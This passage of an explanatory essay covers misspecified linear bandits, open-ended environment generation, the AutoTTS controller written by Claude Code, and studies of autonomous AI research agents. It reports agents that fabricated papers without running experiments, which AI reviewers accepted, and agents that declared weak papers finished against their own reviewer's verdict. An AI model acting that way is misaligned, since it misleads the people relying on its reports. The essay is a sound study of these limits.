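Suppose the true yield rises from 40% at 20 degrees to a peak of 90% near 62 degrees, then falls to 50% at 100 degrees. The chemist uses LinUCB and assumes that yield is a linear function of temperature. The program's estimate is therefore a straight line, and its bonus is smallest in the middle and curves upwards on both sides. The highest upper bound is always at one end of the range, so the program only tries 20 and 100 degrees.

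If α = 1 and each measurement equals its true average, the program does the following:

| Trials | At 20 degrees | At 100 degrees | Estimate for 60 degrees | Upper bound for 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 41% | 72% |
| 100 | 21 | 79 | 44% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 54 | 946 | 45% | 52% |

The true yield at 60 degrees is 90%. The program's upper bound is already too low after ten trials, and it falls further as the program gets more data. The program settles on 100 degrees and loses about 40 percentage points of yield on every trial. Its data never contradict its assumption, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

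One trial at 60 degrees would expose the mistake, but nothing in the program leads it to run one. UCB1 would do much better here with just three arms, at 20, 60 and 100 degrees, because it doesn't assume that the arms are related.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. They consider any algorithm that achieves the best possible rate of regret whenever rewards are linear. With about √T arms and T trials, such an algorithm can try most of the bad arms only a few times. They pick one of these neglected arms and raise its reward until it is the best. That arm is now an exception to the linear assumption, and the algorithm has a fair chance of never running the trials that would reveal the exception, in which case its regret grows in proportion to T.

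Their remedy is to test the assumption first. If there are d features, the program measures d + 1 arms and uses the first d to predict the last. If the prediction is clearly wrong, it ignores the features and switches to UCB. With the chemist's two features, a constant and the temperature, it would measure 20 and 100 degrees, predict 45% for 60 degrees and find 90%. This test works only if most arms deviate from the line. If just one does, the program will probably not measure it. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) instead runs LinUCB and ordinary UCB together, with guarantees for both linear and arbitrary rewards.

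### How a small error enters the regret

In most real problems, the assumption is slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose each option's average reward is within ε of a linear function of its d features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose regret after n trials with k options is at most

C · [√(dn · ln(nk)) + εn√d · ln n],

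where C is a constant. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and its average per trial goes to zero. The second term is the cost of the wrong assumption, and it grows at least in proportion to n. If ε is 0.01 and there are 100 features, ε√d is 0.1. An error of one percentage point can therefore cost about ten points on every trial, before the constant and the logarithm.

To see how a small error can do so much damage, suppose one option out of k has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. With enough features, a designer can give every option a feature vector almost at right angles to all the others. For each option, some linear function then equals 1 there and is within ε of 0 everywhere else. The linear model is accurate to within ε whichever option has the reward, so the features don't help to find it. Any program that is certain to find it must test (k + 1)/2 options on average.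 With ε = 0.1 and a million options, the construction needs about 11,000 features and the search takes about half a million tests. The chemist had the same problem with a reaction that worked only in a narrow temperature range.

The construction comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which shows that the problem is worse when an agent makes H decisions in a row. If the error in its estimated values is around √(H/d), the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with H, even if the agent knows exactly where every action leads and there is no noise. Better exploration of the states therefore wouldn't help.

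How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the features in the construction are uninformative, even though they allow accurate approximation. Du and colleagues had already argued that almost any way of generating features leads to a hard case like theirs. But their argument combines the features with rewards chosen to be difficult, and a chemist who picks features that affect the yield may avoid such cases.

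Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some sets of features, every algorithm has a regret of at least

ε · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1) / (8 ln k))

on some problem. The loss is therefore unavoidable when there are too many options to test. When there are few, this limit stops growing with n, and a program can test every option and ignore the features.

This problem is less severe for a program that only predicts. If the cases it predicts come from the same source as its training data, its average squared error is about ε², with no factor of d, plus a term that shrinks with more data. An agent looking for the best option must be right about individual options, including ones it has hardly tried. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that prior information matters more to such an agent than in supervised learning.

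They also show that LinUCB's ordinary bonus can be far too small. In their example, the program has no choice during the first half of its trials and must take options with tiny rewards. An error of 0.01 on these reverses the signs of both its weights. In the second half, it can choose between rewards of 0.5 and 0, and if there are enough trials, it chooses 0 every time. A larger bonus fixes this, but the designer has to know ε to set it.

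Bogunovic and Krause enlarge GP-UCB's bonus in the same way, and give a second algorithm that doesn't need ε as an input. They prove that regret proportional to εn is unavoidable in general, but their own upper bound is higher by a factor of √γ(n), where γ(n) is the maximum information gain. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes that factor, up to logarithms, for kernels that meet some extra conditions. The agent then loses about ε per trial, however many trials it runs.

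If a model badly underestimates poor options but ranks the best option first, the agent still chooses well. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) defines a different condition on the model's error under which LinUCB's average regret goes to zero.

### Programs, obstacle courses and new tasks

Designers can avoid too narrow a hypothesis class by using a very broad one, such as computer programs, which can describe straight lines, curves and much else. ERA's search over programs can reach methods that no designer listed, but its task, data and score stay fixed. A broad class also doesn't guarantee that the agent will test the hypotheses in it. AIXI, for example, can fail to do so if its prior is badly chosen.

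Another way is to generate new environments along with the agents that learn in them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues did this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), or POET, with simulated two-legged walkers. POET starts with one walker on easy ground and then repeats these steps:

- It makes new obstacle courses by changing existing ones, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
- It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier ones.
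- It trains a walker on each course.
- It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces any that do worse than a newcomer.

Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers that trained on them directly. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. A copy of it had to stand up to get over stumps, and when POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it walked better than the original.

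POET adds new courses for its walkers to practise on, but its designers chose the kinds of obstacle and the numbers that describe them, so it could never generate a door or a ladder. The walker's body, the physics and the reward for moving forward also stay fixed.

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, removes some of these limits. A language model describes a new task for a simulated robot, then writes Python code for the environment, the reward and the test of success. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar earlier ones. If it is, the robot trains on it, and the result helps the model choose later tasks. OMNI-EPIC can therefore add doors and ladders, and each new task has its own test of success.

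People still provide the simulator, the robot's design and the training method. They also tell the language model to look for tasks that are interesting, learnable and worthwhile, and the model interprets those words using what it learned from human writing. OMNI-EPIC changes what counts as success on a task, but not the standard it uses to choose tasks.

### A search rule that Claude Code wrote

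In the examples so far, designers also wrote the rule that decides what to try next. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write such a rule. Their system, AutoTTS, addresses how much computation to use on a question. A language model can attempt a maths problem many times and take a majority vote, but this wastes computation if the first few attempts agree. A rule, or controller, decides when to start another attempt, continue one, drop one or stop altogether.

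Zheng and colleagues built the environment and defined these actions, what information the controller received, and the goal of high accuracy with little computation. They also recorded 128 attempts at each problem, with the model's current answer every 500 tokens (pieces of text). Claude Code could then test a controller by replaying the recordings, without running the model again. In each of five rounds, it studied the earlier controllers and logs of their decisions, then wrote a new one. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

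The winning controller follows the trend in its confidence:

- It stops only when its average confidence is high and isn't falling.
- It starts new attempts when confidence stalls, and holds back when confidence is rising fast.
- It gives extra computing to attempts that agree with the leading answer.
- It drops an attempt only after several rounds of disagreement.

Claude Code developed the controller on one maths competition, and Zheng and colleagues tested it on two others with four sizes of the Qwen3 model. ASC, the hand-written rule in this table, makes one attempt at a time and stops when enough answers agree. The figures are average accuracy, with thousands of tokens per problem in brackets, and β sets how much the controller spends:

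| Model size (parameters) | Majority vote of 64 | ASC | AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | AutoTTS, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.2% (914) | 23.2% (617) | 21.8% (254) | 24.6% (481) |
| 1.7 billion | 34.3% (1,094) | 34.3% (594) | 38.6% (344) | 40.6% (646) |
| 4 billion | 60.1% (1,128) | 60.2% (333) | 59.8% (349) | 60.5% (649) |
| 8 billion | 62.8% (1,196) | 62.8% (486) | 61.1% (379) | 62.7% (711) |

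Zheng and colleagues report that the lower-token setting used 69.5% fewer tokens than the majority vote, with about the same average accuracy. But the average held up only because accuracy rose a lot with one model; it fell slightly with the other three. The setting also used about 35% fewer tokens than ASC overall, though with the 4-billion-parameter model ASC used slightly fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. The controller also did well with a model from another family and on a set of science questions.

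The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes the human role as moving from writing the rules to building the space in which an agent searches for them. Zheng and colleagues also restricted the search itself. Claude Code's early controllers had up to ten settings, so they required every controller to have a single setting, β, that determined all the others. Without this requirement, the agent wrote a controller that gave up on attempts much too early, and average accuracy on all three competitions was 49.0% rather than 53.1%. Removing the logs instead lowered accuracy to 51.6% and raised the number of tokens by 43%.

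AutoTTS found an unforeseen rule inside the space its designers gave it. Zheng and colleagues think people would have struggled to design the rule by intuition, though they didn't test this. Claude Code couldn't add a new kind of action, such as combining two attempts, and was instructed not to change the evaluation. For *From Pareto to Preference* (2026), a follow-up from October, the designers enlarged the space by letting the agent's code also choose between models and sampling settings.

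### How much should designers build in?

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as mastering Go "without human knowledge". In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that much knowledge was built into both programs. Their designers supplied the rules and the tree search, and chose a type of network suited to boards. Marcus concluded that researchers should study which structures to build in, instead of treating built-in structure as an embarrassment.

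The table at the start of this section supports Marcus's description, but AlphaZero found strategies within the rules that its designers hadn't foreseen, so it could do more than repeat what they knew. Marcus's objection is stronger against claims that such a program could enlarge its own space, since AlphaZero couldn't move from chess to shogi until somebody gave it the new rules. But some of what designers supply can later turn out to be unnecessary. MuZero, its 2019 successor, learned its own model of each game for planning and still matched AlphaZero's strength.

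Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building in human knowledge helps a system at first but eventually limits it, and that general methods that can use more computing power, especially search and learning, work better in the long run. He wants designers to build in only the methods for making discoveries. Tree search is one of these methods, so Sutton and Marcus could agree on what AlphaZero contains and still disagree about how much knowledge of a particular subject designers should add.

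The chemist's straight line illustrates Sutton's lesson, because the assumption speeds up learning at first but makes the best temperature impossible to find. AutoTTS provides evidence both for and against that lesson. The agent's rule mostly did better than hand-written ones, but it needed a human-imposed restriction, at least with only five rounds of search. *The Bitter Lesson* discusses finding solutions and enlarging the space of possible ones, but says little about who should choose the measure of success.

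In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences such as a person's heart rate or exam results. If human experts instead judge each idea before anyone tries it, an agent can't learn to prefer good ideas that the experts underrate. Measured rewards therefore make unforeseen discoveries easier, but they don't by themselves let the agent change its goal. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into a reward and adjust it when users are dissatisfied. The reward can then change, but user satisfaction remains the fixed standard for changing it. Without such a standard, an agent could choose a reward on which it already scores well.

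*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness from an observer's point of view. A system is open-ended if its products keep becoming harder for the observer to predict, but seeing more of them helps the observer predict later ones. A stream of coin flips doesn't qualify, because seeing earlier flips doesn't help the observer predict later ones. AlphaGo does, because its moves surprised experts, who could then learn from them.

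This definition requires only that a system's discoveries be unforeseen and teach the observer something. AlphaGo meets it without adding a move to Go or changing what counts as winning. A fixed space may eventually run out of surprises, but in a game as large as Go that could take longer than anyone will watch. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer, as surprise did in AutoDiscovery. A system wouldn't count as open-ended for mathematicians if none of them could follow its proofs.

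## What have self-directed research agents found?

When an agent chooses its own hypotheses, somebody still has to decide whether its findings are true and whether they matter. Researchers have judged agents' findings by comparing them with existing human findings, asking experts or language models to rate them, and testing them in a laboratory. Agents look much better by some of these methods than by others.

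### Findings that the agents weren't shown

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took their questions from three papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents each paper's main question and the materials to study it, but not its findings, and cut off web access. The questions were:

- Does a program that learned a box-pushing puzzle without a built-in planner still form plans internally?
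- Do a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure, so that its outputs after some texts can be combined to approximate its outputs after another?
- How do recurrent neural networks, which read inputs one at a time and carry a memory forward, store information about time and forget it?

The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community of six agents that run on models from three companies. They choose their own research directions, request experiments from a coding assistant, message each other and publish papers for the others to read. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick. A separate agent then combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

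Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 sub-discoveries. A GPT-5.5 agent counted a sub-discovery as recovered if the report made substantially the same claim and gave evidence for it. Each question had three runs, and each run's score was the average of nine gradings, three for each of three versions of the report. A blinded expert assessment agreed closely with the automatic grades.

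| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a puzzle program | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions with three different language models. All the systems had the same total experiment time.

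The puzzle paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have seen its findings in training. But the rival systems used the same models and recovered far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead. Chung also co-wrote the puzzle paper, which is a reason to repeat the test on questions that Station's designers haven't studied.

The score measures only what a report includes, with no deduction for weak or trivial claims, so a high score doesn't mean that the report would make a good paper.

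Agents did worst on findings that required building on earlier ones. In the puzzle task, they could usually find where the program represented its future moves, but often couldn't use those representations to change its behaviour. They never discovered that the program plans in two directions. In the recurrent-network task, agents had to train the networks themselves. They often worked on improving the networks' memory, which has a clear score, and neglected how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

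Du and Chung also ran Station once on each of two questions with no hidden paper. The first was about subliminal learning, in which a language model's preference for cats can pass to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents found that the preference transferred best when the second model's trainable add-on was medium-sized. Other researchers had already reported this, but only after the agents' models were trained. The agents also restored the effect with a large add-on by training only the model's early layers, which Du and Chung believe is new. The second question was how to reduce errors in a model that answers questions about images. The agents raised its score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40 by halving part of the output of its last two layers. People picked these findings from everything the agents produced, so the findings don't show how often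 runs of Station produce something worthwhile.

### Giving up after one small test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on the questions behind two papers that weren't yet public, so no model could have seen the findings. One paper was about how language models adopt personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it is used to. Each paper's authors wrote out its question without hinting at a promising approach. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for a conference.

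The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of GPU computing. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the graders' own first ideas.

The agents abandoned those hypotheses too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It tried one, got some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. It also gave up its planned main claim, that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviour, after an early test showed no effect. In the other project, the agent dropped its initial hypotheses one by one as experiments failed, and decided to write a paper about a negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that a few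 failed signals don't rule out every signal inside the model. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

The greedy program made the same mistake with catalyst B. If a small test detects a true effect only 40% of the time, an agent that drops a hypothesis after one null result will abandon 60% of its correct ideas. Requiring three independent null results would reduce this to 22%. Kirgis and colleagues' agents started each time with their most ambitious idea and moved on when it failed, so they ended up with their weakest.

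The agents could have afforded more tests, since one spent just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. Both declared their papers finished before the original deadline, although their own AI reviewer still recommended rejection. Kirgis and colleagues gave them an extra day. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews included many of the graders' objections, but listed them among numerous minor ones. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

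Station has a rule against abandoning a research direction early. One agent becomes the Supervisor, which can't run experiments, publish papers or suggest research directions. After a warm-up period, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a human researcher would care about the work, and promise to continue for at least 60 ticks, a fifth of the run. The Supervisor has instructions to reject almost every request to change direction sooner. It may accept a missing software package as a reason, but not a negative result. Every 50 ticks, each agent must also stop for Meta Reflection, in which GPT-5.5 plays an outside expert and criticises the agent's recent work.

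Du and Chung removed both mechanisms and repeated the puzzle task three times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or by about two of the 11 sub-discoveries, and the average project shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The agents mostly lost findings that depended on earlier ones. Because both mechanisms were removed at once, we can't tell the effect of the 60-tick rule from that of Meta Reflection. Even without either, Station recovered three times as much as the best rival on this task, so most of its lead must come from something else, such as its mixture of models or the agents' ability to read each other's papers.

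Like Robbins's reserved tosses, the 60-tick commitment doesn't depend on results, so an agent must spend as long on a poor direction as on a good one, which could waste a lot of effort. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

### Rigorous papers on familiar topics

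People supplied the question in both of these studies, but they chose only broad themes in a much larger experiment that ran from August to November 2026. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that 35 laboratories chose the models, topics and spending limits for 936 agents on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. The agents then chose their own hypotheses, ran experiments on computers and published 936 studies.

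According to Times Higher Education, 89% of comparable human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, but only 20% of the agents' papers did. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open-weight models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. The spending limits may have contributed, since small models cost less to run. Times Higher Education doesn't say who classified the papers or how they decided what was new.

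Language models judged novelty in a separate comparison. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which. The average scores out of 10 were:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
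| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The difference in novelty is much smaller here than in the count of new ideas. This may be because language models are poor judges of novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites research showing that, compared with human experts, they emphasise technical validity and overlook novelty when reviewing papers.

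The high scores for rigour are also doubtful. Times Higher Education describes the novelty and significance scores as based on text. If the judges rated rigour the same way, they could have missed errors in the code. Báo Mới reports 156 cases in which somebody followed up an important criticism by rerunning the code and checking the data, which reversed the main conclusion in 77 of them. These cases were already questionable, so the rate can't be applied to all the agents' papers, but the reversals show that someone who reads only the text can miss errors that overturn a paper's conclusion. In a more extreme example from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, agents made up papers without running any experiments, and AI review systems accepted as many as 82% of them.

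The agents caught some of these errors themselves. Late in the experiment, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers reran experiments as well as reading papers, and found flaws that reviewers had missed when reading only the text. Agents also often publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues' human graders reached nearly the opposite verdict from the AI judges. On a scale of 1 to 4, they gave the two papers 3 and 2 for originality but only 2 and 1 for quality, because the choice of data was unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow. The graders had worked on the same questions for months, so they were well placed to notice these problems. They also held the papers to the standard of a top conference, whereas the AI judges compared them with recent preprints, many of which would probably fail that standard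 too.

### Testing predictions on yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system whose predictions could fail in a laboratory, whatever a reviewer thought of them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them* describes how it works:

- People supplied about 60,000 recorded relationships about yeast and its metabolism.
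- A logic program searched these for general rules and found 735 sets of them. Combined with measurements of yeast cells, these led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
- The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test.
- A language model designed the experiments and wrote instructions for the robots, which grew the yeast and took samples.

The 1,933 hypotheses therefore shouldn't be counted as discoveries, and the researchers still decided which ones to pursue. The experiments had mixed results. Arginine and caffeine together harmed yeast more than their separate effects would predict. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, but didn't build up inside the cells as expected, so the proposed explanation was probably wrong. Arginine didn't protect yeast from lithium, although the system had predicted it would.

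The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support its explanation. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, which ranked compounds that might better explain resistance and picked aminoadipate. In a new experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers say nobody had shown this effect before.

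The system also keeps its past results, including negative ones, and checks new ideas against them. When it suggested that proline would protect against formic acid, it found that an earlier experiment using proline as a control had contradicted the idea, so it gave the new test a low priority.

The Chalmers system used contrary evidence better than Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, but its task was easier. It had a list of measured compounds to consider next, and yeast growth gave a clear answer. The agents studying the persona question had to work out what would count as an answer. The Chalmers researchers also set the system's scope and safety limits, moved plates between machines and refilled supplies. Ross King, the senior author, says human scientists are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

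*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) gave agents more freedom with physical equipment. People built the apparatus and set its operating limits. Within those limits, the agents chose a research question about calibration, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment before it ran.

### Would stronger models choose better?

Differences in setup and grading help reconcile Station's 62.7% with Kirgis and colleagues' two rejections. The Station agents usually started with materials that suited the question, such as a trained model, and got credit for each correct finding. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to choose their own data, and graders judged the whole paper. The Station agents also did worst on recurrent networks, where they had to make more of these choices themselves.

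Station's agents had a well-chosen question and still drifted towards minor details. The alphaXiv agents, which had only a theme, mostly chose small variations on existing work. In all three studies, the agents were better at running experiments than at choosing worthwhile ones.

Better models should at least make fewer coding errors. The alphaXiv researchers expect this too, but they predict that original questions will still have to come from people, which their experiment didn't test. The results on Autonomous Science Bench suggest that stronger models can be much better at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed.

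There is less evidence about open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects once, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. They caution that the study had only two questions, and that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became locked into their early beliefs. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team add that their known position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development could influence their work. However, they intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing,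 all of which should have helped the agents.

The design of the system can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 powered Kirgis and colleagues' agents and one version of AI Scientist-v2, which recovered little, but it also powered two of the six agents in Station. Rules like the 60-tick commitment may therefore partly fix early abandonment, even without a stronger model. Station's rules did less to make the agents choose questions a human expert would value.

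*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is more optimistic. Its agents spent a few weeks on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science and produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs. The researchers conclude that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research, at least in those areas. A computer can check a formal proof, so agents get clearer feedback on theory than on a question about personas. But this check can't show whether anyone needs the theorem, and the researchers estimate that reviewing everything the agents wrote would take them months.
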